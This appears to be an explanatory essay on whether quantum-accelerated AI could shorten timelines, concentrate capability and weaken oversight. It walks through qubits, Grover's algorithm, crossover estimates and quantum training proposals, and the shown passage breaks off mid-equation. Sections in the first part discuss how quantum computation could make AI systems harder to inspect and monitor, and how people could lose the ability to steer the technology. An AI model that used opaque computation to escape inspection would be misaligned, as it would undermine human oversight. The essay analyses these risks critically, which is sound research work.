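# Quantum-accelerated AI: whether it could shorten timelines, concentrate capability and weaken oversight

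## The claim, and the quantum computing it rests on

Quantum-accelerated AI is artificial intelligence whose training or operation runs partly on a quantum computer because that is faster or needs less memory. A quantum computer stores and processes information in the states of very small physical systems, such as single atoms or superconducting circuits. It solves some kinds of problem in far fewer steps than an ordinary (classical) computer. Researchers have proposed quantum versions of most standard machine-learning methods, but Spiropulu and Neven (2026), in *Quantum + AI = Quantum AI*, describe quantum computing and AI as largely distinct technologies today, although they expect the two to merge.

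Some writers worry about what such a merger would bring. They warn that quantum computers could bring advanced AI forward, leave it with the few who own the machines, and make it harder to inspect and regulate. The warning usually comes in one piece, but it needs five separate premises:

1. Quantum computers will speed up work that matters to AI.
2. Large enough machines will exist before developers build advanced AI by other means.
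3. The speedup will be large enough to move timelines, meaning the dates by which people expect advanced AI.
4. Few developers or governments will have access to the machines.
5. A quantum computation is harder to inspect and monitor than a classical one.

An earlier arrival of advanced AI would require the first three of these together. A quantum computer that arrives in 2045 cannot hasten an AI built in 2035, however fast it is. Concentration of capability depends less on dates. It would require restricted access and a worthwhile speedup, but the owners of quantum machines could still pull ahead after advanced AI had arrived without quantum computing.

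Quantum computing could weaken oversight with a much smaller speedup than it would need to shorten timelines or concentrate capability. If a quantum processor made one stage of training 20% cheaper, nobody's timeline would change and no rival would fall hopelessly behind. But a developer might still adopt it to save money, and part of the system would then run where an inspector cannot simply look. A big speedup would be necessary only for hiding a developer from regulators who track AI chips, because the quantum machine would have to replace a good share of those chips.

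### Who makes the claim

The hope behind the first premise started from AI's growing demand for computing power. In *The Holy Grail of Quantum Artificial Intelligence*, Gabor, Sünkel and colleagues (2020) cited a well-known chart showing that the computation behind AI breakthroughs doubled every 3.5 months, against 18 months for Moore's law, the old rule of thumb for progress in chips. That is roughly elevenfold growth a year against 1.6-fold. They thought that progress would slow, research would become exponentially more expensive, or someone would find more efficient algorithms or a new source of computing power. Specialised classical chips help, they argued, but only quantum computing might offer an exponential gain to match the exponential demand. However, AI's need for a speedup is not evidence that a quantum computer can provide one for the kind of work AI does, and developers have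 since met the demand mostly by filling enormous data centres with classical processors.

Sevilla and Moreno (2019) had raised most of the worries a year earlier in *Implications of Quantum Computing for Artificial Intelligence Alignment Research*. (Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what people actually want from them.) The open questions at the end of their short article include whether the concentration of quantum computers in few hands could affect how artificial general intelligence is developed, how easily anyone could monitor the labs that have them, and whether faster brute-force search could lead to more opaque AI. But they concluded that quantum computing matters little to alignment research. They reasoned that quantum computing has so far found faster solutions to problems that were already precisely stated, while alignment still has no agreed problem statement.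 Alignment researchers can therefore, in their view, treat a quantum computer as a black box that does certain computations faster.

That conclusion covers only what alignment researchers needed to know in 2019, when, on Sevilla and Moreno's reading, most of the work dealt with designing an agent's incentives and little of it with monitoring a running system. They made an exception for monitoring. In a shorter version of the article, *Implications of Quantum Computing for Artificial Intelligence alignment research (ABRIDGED)*, they call the difficulty of reading a quantum computer's contents the biggest challenge the technology poses for alignment. They also labelled the whole piece exploratory. It seems a mistake to cite it as a finding that quantum computers are either safe or dangerous.

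Later writers sound more alarmed. *Envisioning Responsible Quantum Software Engineering and Quantum Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns that quantum computing could concentrate power in the nations and corporations that develop it first. It asks whether "quantum colonialism" might follow, and who would be responsible for the failures of quantum AI systems that humans could no longer oversee. It doesn't estimate how likely any of this is.

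The most dramatic version of the claim comes from Mauritz Kop, founding director of the Stanford Center for Responsible Quantum Technology. His essay *Quantum Event Horizon* is a community post on Futurium, a European Commission platform, so it gives his position and not the Commission's. The attached file is dated June 10, 2025. Kop expects AI agents to become "quantum-AI agents within 3 to 5 years", or between 2028 and 2030. He describes a winner-takes-all race in which the first actor to achieve a decisive breakthrough may gain irreversible dominance. He also argues that quantum physics makes direct monitoring significantly harder than it is for classical AI, and he wants an international agency to deal with these problems. In a summary on his blog, Innovation, Quantum-AI Technology & Law, he calls the event horizon a tipping point beyond which people may lose the ability to steer the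 technology.

Kop does not derive his timeline of three to five years from anything, and the hardware gives some reason to doubt it. His agents would be able to break classical encryption. *Quantum computing in the second quantum century* (2025), a December 2025 keynote by the physicist John Preskill published by Quantum Frontiers, reports that the best estimate of what this requires, under standard assumptions, had just fallen from 20 million physical qubits to a little under one million. (Qubits are the basic units of quantum information.) Quantinuum's Helios machine, which set a record for error correction in October 2026, has 98, according to Live Science's *'A new record in quantum error correction'*. Other designs already have thousands, with higher error rates. The estimate has fallen fast and could fall again, but three to five years still looks short.

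Maria Spiropulu, a particle physicist at Caltech, and Hartmut Neven, who runs Google's quantum AI laboratory, make probably the strongest recent case for the first premise, though one would expect optimism from people who build quantum computers. They argue that physics determines which operations a computer can perform, so the most advanced AI will eventually use the richest operations that physics allows, which are quantum. They present this as good news and predict it for AI's hundredth birthday, around 2056 if one counts from the Dartmouth workshop that founded the field. Many of their concrete examples come from physics and chemistry, where a quantum computer would produce data for an otherwise classical AI. On whether the theoretical advantages of quantum machine learning matter in practice, they write, "We don't know yet."

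Few sources address the warning directly. The forum post *Can Quantum Computation be used to mitigate existential risk?* counted 10 posts tagged with quantum computing on the Effective Altruism Forum, where people discuss large-scale risks, against 2,431 tagged with AI safety. A PhD student in quantum computing commented that the neglect might be explained by timing. The student expected advanced AI and useful quantum computers to arrive at about the same time, and did not see this as a reason to work on the quantum side. This comment casts doubt on the second premise, and the student had no obvious motive to talk the field down. On the same forum, Mantas Mazeika asked what a superintelligence could do once it had a quantum computer, and remarked that few people were discussing the question or were qualified to tackle it. None of these sources gives numerical arguments for all five premises.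 Most of the evidence comes from quantum computing research, which was usually written with questions other than AI risk in mind.

### How a quantum computer computes

A classical bit is either 0 or 1. A quantum bit, or qubit, has two basic states as well, which physicists write |0⟩ and |1⟩, but Klusch, Lässig and colleagues (2024), in *Quantum Artificial Intelligence*, give its general state as

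α|0⟩ + β|1⟩

where α and β are complex numbers with |α|² + |β|² = 1. These numbers are the qubit's amplitudes. When both differ from zero, the qubit is in a superposition of the two states. A measurement returns 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|², and it leaves the qubit in whichever state it returned, so the old amplitudes are gone. Keeping a spare copy to look at later doesn't work either, because quantum mechanics rules out any procedure for copying an unknown quantum state.

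The list of amplitudes doubles in length with each added qubit. Three qubits have eight amplitudes, one for each string from 000 to 111, and n qubits have 2ⁿ, so thirty qubits have about a billion. An elementary operation, or gate, multiplies the entire list by a matrix, which must be reversible and keep the sum of the squares at 1. One physical operation therefore corresponds to a lot of arithmetic, but measuring the thirty qubits returns only thirty bits. The amplitudes determine only the probability of each possible 30-bit string.

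So far this sounds like an elaborate way of tossing coins. Amplitudes differ from probabilities in one crucial respect: they can be negative, and so they can cancel. Take one qubit in state |0⟩ and apply the Hadamard gate, which turns |0⟩ into (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and |1⟩ into (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2. A measurement at this point would give 0 or 1 with equal odds, exactly like a coin. Now apply the same gate a second time without measuring. The state becomes

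½(|0⟩ + |1⟩) + ½(|0⟩ − |1⟩) = |0⟩

The two contributions to |1⟩, +½ and −½, cancel, and the two contributions to |0⟩ add up to 1, so a measurement always gives 0. A second toss of a real coin, by contrast, never undoes the first. The adding and cancelling of contributions is called interference, and quantum algorithms get their speed by controlling it.

The same example shows where the worry about inspection comes from. If somebody measures the qubit between the two gates, it becomes definitely 0 or definitely 1. The second gate then makes it equally likely to give 0 or 1 as the final answer, so the measurement has ruined the computation.

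A quantum computer can put a million candidate answers into superposition and run a checking routine on all of them together. Popular accounts often describe this as trying all answers at once. But each candidate then has an amplitude of 1/1,000, so a measurement picks the right one with a probability of one in a million, which is no better than guessing. *Can Quantum Computation be used to mitigate existential risk?* credits the computer scientist Scott Aaronson with the point that checking in parallel gives no advantage on its own. To gain one, an algorithm has to arrange the interference so that the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel and those of right answers grow before the measurement. How well this can work depends on the problem, and for most problems it works only moderately well.

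### Two sizes of speedup

"Moderately well" usually means a quadratic speedup. A task that takes N steps on a classical computer takes about √N on a quantum one, so searching a million possibilities takes about a thousand steps.

This does not make the quantum computer a thousand times faster, because each of its steps may take longer. If a quantum step takes a thousand times as long as a classical step, the two machines finish that search together. If it takes a million times as long, they finish together only on a task of a trillion classical steps, for which the quantum computer needs a million. The task size at which the two take equal time is called the crossover point. For a quadratic speedup, it grows with the square of the ratio between the step times, so making each quantum step ten times slower raises the crossover point a hundredfold.

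With an exponential speedup, the quantum step count grows only with the logarithm of the problem size, or with a power of the logarithm. If a task takes about a billion (2³⁰) classical steps, a quantum algorithm whose step count equals the base-2 logarithm of that number needs 30. Even if each quantum step takes a million times longer, the quantum algorithm finishes more than thirty times sooner, and each doubling of the task adds just one step.

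The most famous example is factoring large numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quantum Computing* (2006) traces the general interest in the field to Peter Shor's 1994 factoring algorithm. Spiropulu and Neven say that factoring a 2,048-bit number would take trillions of years on a classical supercomputer and hours on a quantum computer. This comparison uses the best known classical method, and no one has proved that a fast one is impossible.

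Exponential speedups for AI face an obstacle that factoring avoids, because a number to be factored is short, whereas training data is long and starts out on ordinary disks. The obvious method of turning a billion ordinary numbers into a quantum state (data loading) takes about a billion steps, as many as the classical computer needed. Getting a classical answer out (readout) requires measurement, which yields few bits and destroys the state. Much of the argument about timelines depends on whether AI's workload can get an exponential speedup despite these limits, or only a quadratic one.

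### Errors, and why logical gates are slow

Everything above assumed perfect qubits. Real ones are disturbed by heat, vibration and other noise. Quantum Frontiers reports that the better superconducting machines make an error in roughly one of every thousand two-qubit gates. Today's processors can run computations of a few thousand such gates, but according to Preskill's keynote, a wide range of applications would need billions or trillions.

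Error correction is supposed to close the gap. It spreads the state of one qubit over several physical qubits, which together form a logical qubit. The machine repeatedly compares neighbouring physical qubits, in effect checking whether they agree. These comparisons reveal errors but not the protected state, so they don't destroy it. A classical program called the decoder uses the pattern of disagreements to work out what went wrong. The cycle repeats between a thousand and a million times a second, depending on the hardware.

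A code's distance is the smallest number of physical errors that can corrupt the logical qubit undetected. In the October 2026 experiment on Helios, Quantinuum used a code that needs 7, 19 and 37 physical qubits at distances 3, 5 and 7. Each increase in distance cut the errors about twelvefold. Live Science reports that at distance 7, about five errors per million rounds of checking went uncorrected, against 772 per million for Google's Willow chip in comparable tests. Quantinuum (2026) says this puts it on course for a fully error-corrected machine by 2029.

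If the trend continues, the code has to grow by six or seven more steps of the same kind, to a distance of about 20, to get from five errors in a million to one in a trillion. At that distance, the pattern 7, 19, 37 reaches about 300 physical qubits per logical qubit, so a hundred logical qubits would need about 30,000. The Vanguard USA's *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity* (2026) gives the same figure, citing the company's own projection. The estimate holds only if the factor of twelve still applies in a machine about 300 times the size of Helios.

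The record is for memory, meaning logical qubits that sit idle. When two of them took part in a simple operation, the error rate was roughly ten times higher. Steven Flammia of Virginia Tech, who was not involved in the work, told New Scientist that it remains to be seen whether error rates stay low in more complex operations.

Headline counts of logical qubits need similar care. Ivezic (2026), in *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection*, explains that Infleqtion encoded 30 logical qubits in 80 atoms with a distance-2 code, which can detect errors but can't correct them. Rojas (2026), in *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes*, reports a calculation on 70 error-corrected logical qubits that no supercomputer could check in reasonable time. Rojas's article is a press report, and a qubit count without an error rate gives little indication of how long the machine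 could sustain a computation.

Protection also takes time. In common designs for superconducting chips, one logical gate takes about as many rounds of checking as the code's distance. With rounds of a microsecond and a distance of 20, a logical gate takes 20 microseconds, while its classical counterpart takes less than a billionth of a second. A billion logical gates in a row would take five and a half hours. Machines that use single atoms as qubits need about a millisecond per round, so the same billion gates would take more than seven months at the same number of rounds, although Quantum Frontiers notes that being able to move atoms around reduces the number of rounds and offsets part of the delay. The T gate is the most demanding common logical gate because the usual codes offer no direct way to perform it, so the machine has to prepare and purify a special helper state for each one.

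### What an AI system spends its time on

Modern AI systems are mostly neural networks. A neuron, the basic unit of a network, multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds the results, and passes on a signal if the sum is high enough. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons has a million weights, which form a matrix. Running the layer means multiplying that matrix by the list of inputs. A large model stacks many layers and has billions of weights or more.

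Training sets the weights. The network processes a batch of examples, a program measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and backpropagation works back through the layers to calculate how each weight contributed to the error. The program then adjusts every weight slightly and repeats the process many thousands of times. The backward pass also consists of matrix multiplications, about two for each one in the forward pass. Inference is the use of the trained network. A chatbot runs its network once for roughly every word or piece of a word it produces. Nearly all the work in both training and inference is matrix multiplication, which is why developers buy chips that do little else. Spiropulu and Neven put the energy for training one large language model at about 10 gigawatt-hours, or ten hours' output of a nuclear power plant.

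People got excited because a quantum gate multiplies a list of 2ⁿ amplitudes by a matrix in a single operation. Gabor and colleagues described the most ambitious use, a "Holy Grail" that would run all the rounds of training in superposition instead of in a slow loop. None of the methods in their survey came close to replacing that much of the process. They suggest this may be because real machines keep their quantum states for too short a time.

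Gates also match neural networks less closely than they appear to. A gate's matrix must be reversible and preserve the total probability, but a trained weight matrix and a neuron's threshold generally meet neither requirement. Quantum algorithms can work around this, but doing so requires extra gates.

### What does not count as quantum-accelerated AI

The label "quantum AI" covers several things that the claim does not. Klusch and colleagues use it both for quantum computing applied to AI and for AI that helps to build and run quantum computers. The second kind already works. AlphaQubit, a decoder from Google DeepMind and Google's quantum team, uses the same type of neural network as language models to infer errors from the pattern of checks, and it made fewer mistakes than the best hand-designed decoders. Such tools run on classical chips and bear on the claim only indirectly, in that the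 second premise becomes a little more likely if AI speeds up the construction of quantum computers.

"Quantum-inspired" software runs on classical chips as well. It borrows mathematical ideas from quantum physics or quantum algorithms, and Gabor and colleagues include it in their definition of quantum AI. It may well be useful, but it raises none of the special worries about access or inspection, because anyone with an ordinary computer can run it, stop it halfway and read out every number.

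Quantum annealers cause the most confusion because they are real quantum hardware and companies have sold them for years. An annealer encodes a problem in a physical system so that low-energy states correspond to good solutions, then lets the system settle towards low energy. The problem must be to choose zeros and ones x₁, x₂, … that minimise the sum of all terms Qᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ, for given numbers Qᵢⱼ. Many scheduling and routing problems fit that form. An annealer does not guarantee the best solution, and it is not a universal quantum computer, so it can't run Shor's algorithm or the other gate-based algorithms with proven speedups. The claim about AI depends on error-corrected, gate-based machines, and a good result from an annealer is not evidence about those machines.

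## Faster search and inference: the quadratic speedup

Many proposals for speeding up AI with a quantum computer build on a search algorithm that Lov Grover published in 1996. It finds the right answer among N candidates when a program can check each candidate but there is no information about which ones are more likely to be right. A classical computer has to check half of them on average. Grover's algorithm needs about 0.785 × √N checks.

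### How Grover's algorithm works

The machine first puts all N candidates into superposition, each with an amplitude of 1/√N. It then repeats two operations:

1. It runs the checking routine on the whole superposition and flips the sign of the amplitude of any candidate that passes. The measurement probabilities stay the same, because squaring removes the sign.
2. It replaces every amplitude a with 2m − a, where m is the average of all the amplitudes. A fixed sequence of gates does this, whichever candidate has the minus sign.

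With four candidates, one round is enough. Each starts at ½, and the sign flip changes the right one to −½. The average is then ¼, so the three wrong candidates go to 2 × ¼ − ½ = 0 and the right one goes to 2 × ¼ + ½ = 1. A measurement is now certain to give the right answer.

With a million candidates, the right answer starts at 1/1,000, and each early round adds about 2/1,000, so it goes to 3/1,000, then 5/1,000, and so on. The exact amplitude after k rounds is

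sin((2k + 1)θ), where sin θ = 1/√N

This reaches 1 when (2k + 1)θ equals π/2. For large N, θ is almost exactly 1/√N, which gives k ≈ (π/4)√N ≈ 0.785√N, or 785 rounds for a million candidates. After 1,570 rounds the amplitude is back near zero, so the machine has to stop near round 785.

*Quantum-Accelerated Wireless Communications* (2025) notes that Grover's speedup is provably optimal for unstructured search, meaning no algorithm can do better, and that it in effect halves the size of the problem. A quantum computer searching all 100-bit strings needs roughly as many checks as a classical computer searching all 50-bit strings. That is a huge saving, but the number of checks still grows exponentially with the length of the string.

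Amplitude amplification generalises the method. If a procedure produces a good answer with probability p, a classical computer has to repeat it about 1/p times to get one. If the procedure runs as a quantum circuit, the same two operations can raise the amplitude of the good answers, and about 0.785/√p rounds are enough. Grover's algorithm is the special case in which the procedure picks a candidate uniformly at random, so that p = 1/N.

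### Where an AI system could use it

Planning is an obvious use for the quadratic speedup. A system that considers ten possible moves at each step has 10¹⁰ ten-step plans to check, and 10²⁰ twenty-step plans. With the speedup, it could search twenty steps ahead using about as many checks as it previously needed for ten. The speedup also applies to searching over candidate proofs or computer programs, provided that a program can recognise a good candidate.

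Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, also involves searching for the best action. Gundlach, Kukina and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap*, list this search as a possible use of Grover's algorithm, along with the search for good hyperparameters (settings, such as the size of each training step, that developers choose before training). Both tasks require finding the largest or smallest value in a list, which a variant of the algorithm can do. But Grover's algorithm easily fails when the check on each candidate gives random results. Training runs usually involve randomness, so a developer would have to remove it first.

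Sampling looks like the closest match to how people use language models now. A model might solve a hard problem once in a million attempts, and amplitude amplification would replace those attempts with 785 rounds. But the entire model would have to run on the quantum computer, with no measurement until the end. Each round would also have to undo its intermediate calculations, because any leftover data would disrupt the interference.

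### A worked example

This calculation uses assumed figures and is not a published estimate. A model with 10¹¹ parameters (weights) scores each candidate in 2×10¹¹ operations, one multiplication and one addition per parameter. A graphics processor (GPU), the usual chip for AI, performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, so it scores a candidate in 0.0002 seconds. If each operation on a quantum computer takes 100 logical gates, run in sequence at one microsecond each, scoring one candidate takes 2×10⁷ seconds, or about 230 days.

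The quantum computer is therefore 10¹¹ times slower per candidate. The two machines finish together when

N × 2×10⁻⁴ = 0.785 × √N × 2×10⁷

which gives √N ≈ 7.9×10¹⁰ and N ≈ 6×10²¹ candidates. At that size, each machine needs about 1.2×10¹⁸ seconds, nearly three times the age of the universe.

These assumptions favor the quantum computer. A logical gate on a superconducting machine would more plausibly take 20 microseconds, and the example leaves out the operations needed to undo each calculation. It also assumes the GPU checks every candidate, although on average it would find the answer halfway through. Even so, scoring one candidate takes 2×10¹³ gates. *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) targets broad practical advantage with machines that can run 10⁹ to 10¹² operations, so the first candidate alone would require 20 times the top of that range.

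The gap is even wider for a search of ordinary size, such as one with a million candidates. A GPU scores them all in 200 seconds. The quantum computer needs only 785 rounds, but they take about 500 years.

A smaller model shortens the time needed to reach the crossover point but does not move the point itself, because both machines speed up by the same factor. Even if each check took only 1,000 operations, the two machines would need about 200 years to reach it.

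Parallel computing makes a quantum advantage harder to reach. P GPUs can divide the candidates among themselves and finish P times sooner. The quantum computer then catches up only when the list is P² times as long, because √N must grow by a factor of P. A thousand GPUs raise the crossover point from 6×10²¹ candidates to 6×10²⁷, and a search at the crossover point takes a thousand times as long.

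Quantum computers gain less than GPUs from splitting up a search. If P quantum computers each take N/P candidates, each needs √(N/P) rounds, so the group is only √P times faster than one machine. For example, 10,000 quantum computers finish only 100 times faster than one. With equal numbers of GPUs and quantum computers, the crossover point still rises by a factor of P, and the running time at that point stays the same.

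Running many gates at once inside one quantum computer helps, and it suits neural networks because their multiplications mostly don't depend on one another. If G gates run together, scoring each candidate takes 1/G of the time, and the crossover point and the wait both fall by a factor of G². With a million gates at a time, the crossover against one GPU drops to 6×10⁹ candidates and the wait to two weeks, which starts to look reasonable, but against a thousand GPUs the wait rises again to 39 years.

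### What the published estimates found

An estimate from Google's quantum laboratory changed many people's minds. *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage* (Babbush, McClean and colleagues, 2020) assumed a superconducting machine that takes 170 microseconds for a Toffoli gate, the quantum version of a basic step of classical logic. A check that needs only 100 such gates takes 17 milliseconds on this machine, against 33 nanoseconds on one classical core. Squaring the quantum time and dividing by the classical time gives a break-even time of 2.4 hours.

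Hardly any useful check is that simple, however, and nobody would run the classical search on a single core. The quantum computer's error correction alone would probably require thousands of classical processors. If 3,000 of them ran the search instead, the break-even time would rise to about a year.

Babbush and colleagues also analysed a more realistic task, a quantum version of simulated annealing. The classical method makes random changes to a solution and, as it runs, accepts fewer of the changes that make the solution worse. Their instance had 512 yes-or-no variables. The table shows how long the quantum computer would have to run to match a classical one. It includes hypothetical cubic and quartic speedups, which would reduce M³ or M⁴ classical steps to M quantum steps.

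| Speedup | 1 classical core | 1,000 cores | 1 million cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 320 days | 880 years | 880,000 years |
| Cubic | 58 minutes | 1.3 days | 40 days |
| Quartic | 2.9 minutes | 29 minutes | 4.9 hours |

Of the speedups in the table, the researchers thought only the quadratic one might be possible with this method. One of them, Hartmut Neven, has recently made one of the most optimistic cases for quantum AI, so hostility towards the field is unlikely to explain the result.

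Three years later, Hoefler, Häner and Troyer (2023), in *Disentangling Hype from Practicality*, compared a hypothetical future quantum computer with a single classical chip, using assumptions that deliberately favoured the quantum computer. It had 10,000 logical qubits and 10-microsecond gates, and could operate on all its qubits at once and connect any pair of them. The classical chip had the size and technology of Nvidia's A100, a GPU from 2020. The quantum computer would perform 10,500 multiplications of 16-bit numbers a second, while the actual A100 performs 195 trillion.

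They then asked how complicated a check could be if the quantum computer had to outperform a classical computer within about two weeks. With a quadratic speedup, there was time for only 0.2 multiplications per check, which is less than one. A cubic speedup allowed 45,800 and a quartic one 2.8 million. The language model in the worked example needs 2×10¹¹ operations per check. A single check would take this machine over 200 days, so even a quartic speedup would not be enough.

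Estimates from 2025 and 2026 reach the same conclusion as earlier ones but find a larger quantum slowdown. Gundlach and colleagues put it at 10¹³, the product of 1,000 for slower gates, 100 for error correction, and 100 million for the extra parallel work that a dollar buys on GPUs. A quadratic speedup then gives an advantage only above 10²⁶ candidates. Comparing machines per dollar seems right for this question, because a developer who could afford a quantum computer could spend the money on many GPUs instead.

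Their forecasts also allow for improving hardware. They find that a hyperparameter search would need about 10²⁴ trials before Grover's algorithm helped, whereas the largest search they knew of had a few hundred. For reinforcement learning, the figure is above 10²⁰ choices. They conclude that, without a breakthrough, quantum computers will not matter much to deep learning in the next decade or two. The model extrapolates from superconducting machines and sets the constant factors in each algorithm to 1, so the exact exponents are unreliable. But the gap for hyperparameter search is more than twenty powers of ten, so the estimate could be far off and Grover's algorithm would still not help.

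Bitcoin mining is close to pure unstructured search, because miners try inputs until one produces a number below a target. If a quadratic speedup gave a practical advantage anywhere, one would expect it to do so there. *Kardashev scale Quantum Computing for Bitcoin Mining* (2026) finds that classical machines still do better on both speed and cost. In *A Realistic End-to-End Runtime Crossover Estimation for Quantum-Enhanced Training* (2026), a paper on training runtime, Wolf, Sakhnenko and colleagues also treat Babbush and Hoefler's conclusions as still valid.

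Some researchers disagree. *Achieving Sub-Exponential Speedup in Gate-Based Quantum Computing for Quadratic Unconstrained Binary Optimization* (2025) combines simulated annealing with Grover's algorithm and claims speedups of 477 to 1,051 times on a 625-bit fermentation problem, using only 32 to 36 qubits. The claim depends on an assumed 100-fold overhead for slow gates, data exchange and repeated Grover rounds. But a 36-qubit search with one right answer needs about 206,000 rounds, which alone exceeds that allowance, so a realistic overhead would probably eliminate the speedup.

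### What would revive the case

Faster error correction would help a lot, because the break-even time for a quadratic speedup falls with the square of the improvement. Babbush and colleagues calculated that, for simulated annealing against 1,000 cores, Toffoli gates ten times faster would cut the break-even time from 880 years to 8.8 years. A hundredfold gain would cut it to 32 days, and a thousandfold gain to 7.7 hours. They thought that more hardware for preparing the helper states could make the gates ten to a hundred times faster, though it would require many more qubits, and that a thousandfold gain would probably need a significant breakthrough.

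Better circuits also help. They made an early estimate from finance, *Quantum algorithm for credit valuation adjustments* (2021), less pessimistic than Babbush and colleagues, though it still advised looking beyond quadratic speedups. *Introducing the Quantum Economic Advantage Online Calculator* (2025) warns that forecasts for Grover's algorithm depend heavily on the assumed overhead and problem size. A surprise is therefore possible, but *Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms* (2025), the report of a US government research workshop, considers it unlikely that current quantum technology will ever match classical computers in operations per second. Any advantage therefore has to come from needing fewer operations.

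For a large neural network, the best hope is probably to run a million gates at once, as in the two-week example above, but that would take a daunting number of qubits. In the design that Hoefler and colleagues used, a unit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers needs about 470 logical qubits, most of them for preparing helper states. Each unit runs its gates one after another, so running a million gates at once would take a million units, or about 470 million logical qubits.

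A speedup greater than quadratic would also help. With a quartic speedup and no parallel gates, the worked example would break even after about 4,600 scorings, which would still take about 2,900 years at 230 days each. Running a million gates at a time would cut the break-even time to about a quarter of an hour. But Grover's algorithm is already optimal for unstructured search, so a quartic speedup must exploit some structure in the problem, and classical programmers often find such structure too. *Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms* describes a simulation of a magnetic material in which a quantum processor beat brute-force classical methods. Later classical calculations reproduced the results by using the structure of the problem.

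Quantum annealing is sometimes proposed as a way around these limits. A commenter on Sevilla and Moreno's article argued that annealing, not Grover's algorithm, would be the application that matters for AI, and suggested considering what machine learning could do with a large speedup on optimisation problems of a few hundred to a few thousand bits. A reply objected that annealing is basically equivalent to quantum walks, which extend Grover's algorithm, and cited Babbush and colleagues' estimate. One of the article's authors added that he doubted there would be speedups beyond quadratic outside contrived problems, and said that parallel computing would erode even the quadratic one.

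The reply goes too far in treating the two methods as the same. *Quantum-Accelerated Wireless Communications* describes them as separate approaches, and an annealer could in principle do better or worse on a given problem. But the commenter offered no evidence for a large speedup, and *Quantum-Accelerated Self-Consistent Field* (2026) still treats Grover's speedup as the baseline for more sophisticated optimisation methods. The objection about parallel computing holds for any method whose advantage turns out to be quadratic.

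### Running a language model on a quantum computer

A quantum computer might speed up the model itself instead of searching over its outputs. Today's language models are transformers, which represent each token (a word or piece of a word) as a list of d numbers. A step called attention compares every token with every other to determine which ones matter for each. For a text of N tokens, this takes about N² comparisons.

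One proposal uses Grover's algorithm to find the few comparisons between tokens that matter. If each token needs to attend to only k others, the number of steps falls from N²d to roughly N¹·⁵k⁰·⁵d. For a million tokens and k = 100, that is a hundredfold reduction. Gundlach and colleagues consider this far too small to make up for the slow quantum hardware.

Guo, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Quantum linear algebra is all you need for Transformer architectures*, went further and designed quantum versions of all the main parts of a transformer layer. They assume that the model is already trained and its weights are available as block encodings. A block encoding is a quantum circuit whose matrix contains the desired matrix, scaled down, in one corner. The larger matrix is needed because quantum gates must be reversible. Building a block encoding for an arbitrary weight matrix would require quantum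 random access memory (QRAM), which a quantum computer can read at many addresses in superposition. Nobody has built QRAM at a useful scale, and Gundlach and colleagues think that a reliable version may be as hard to build as the quantum computer itself, or impossible.

Under favourable conditions, the circuit uses its inputs about d¹·⁵√N times for a single layer, ignoring logarithmic factors, while a classical computer takes about Nd + d² steps. For d = 10,000 and a million tokens, that means 10⁹ uses against 10¹⁰ steps. This is a tenfold saving, but each use is an entire circuit, while a classical step is one operation. Guo and colleagues do not claim an advantage for the complete computation, and say that whether there is one depends on how the inputs are supplied.

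Each run ends with a measurement that yields one token and destroys the quantum state. The next token depends on the one just chosen, so the machine has to start again with the longer text, and a thousand-token answer takes a thousand runs. A classical computer avoids most of this repetition by saving its intermediate results for earlier tokens. A quantum computer can't copy an unknown state into storage, and reading the results out would take many runs, which often eliminates the speedup.

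The same difficulty arises between layers. Guo and colleagues suggest reading out the numbers after each layer and loading them again for the next. If the machine chains the layers together without doing this, the computation required in many cases grows exponentially with the number of layers. *Towards Fault-Tolerant Quantum Deep Learning* (2024) describes another transformer design that also relies on estimating amplitudes, which takes repeated runs of the circuit.

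Rattew, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Inference for Multilayer Neural Networks with Quantum Computers*, report the first method that runs several network layers on a quantum computer without any readout in between. The method applies to a type of network common in image recognition. The part of the quantum state that holds the useful numbers can shrink at every layer, which increases the running time. They found that skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, prevent this shrinking. Classical developers already use skip connections to make deep networks trainable.

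The size of the speedup depends on what is stored in QRAM. If both the weights and the input are, the number of steps grows only with a power of log(N/ε), all raised to the number of layers k, where N is now the size of the input and ε the permitted error. For an input of a million numbers and an error of one in a thousand, log(N/ε) is about 30. With the most favourable power, three layers then take 30³ = 27,000 steps, and ten layers take 30¹⁰, or about 6×10¹⁴. Large language models have dozens of layers. If only the weights are in QRAM, the speedup is quartic and applies to shallow networks.

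The output is again a single sample. Rattew and colleagues mention next-token prediction as a possible use, which would again require a new run for every token. Without QRAM, they can prove only a quadratic speedup for shallow networks, so inference then has the same crossover problem as search.

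## Training a neural network on a quantum computer

An exponential speedup would largely escape the crossover problem of search, and training looks like a better place to find one than inference. A chatbot needs a readout for every token it writes, whereas a training run only has to deliver its weights at the end. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards provably efficient quantum algorithms for large-scale machine-learning models*, make the strongest published case for such a speedup. They designed a quantum version of gradient descent, the standard procedure for training networks. For a model with n weights, T training steps and a permitted error ε, it runs in time

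T × poly(log n, 1/ε)

where "poly" stands for some fixed power. If the training is less well behaved, T becomes T². Classical gradient descent takes time proportional to n × T, because it adjusts every weight at every step. For a trillion weights, log n (to base 2) is only 40. The short form of the theorem leaves the power open, though, and it matters a lot: 40² is 1,600, while 40⁵ is about 100 million.

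"We were surprised to see a lot of potential," said Jens Eisert, one of the physicists involved, in Paul Dailing's article for the University of Chicago. The researchers' core thesis is that training classical neural networks may become a main use of quantum computers. However, they prove a speedup only over classical gradient descent, and they don't rule out that some other classical method could do the job faster.

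### From gradient descent to one linear system

Gradient descent repeats one update:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient

The gradient lists how steeply the model's error (the loss) changes as each weight increases. The learning rate η sets the size of each training step.

A quantum computer can't apply this update directly. Its gates multiply a list of amplitudes by a matrix, which is a linear operation, but the gradient is not linear in the weights. Even a network of two neurons in a row multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, so its squared error contains a w₁²w₂² term. Liu and colleagues get around this in three steps.

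They first write the update as a polynomial. If u is the list of weights, then

change in u = F₀ + F₁u + F₂(u⊗u) + F₃(u⊗u⊗u) + …

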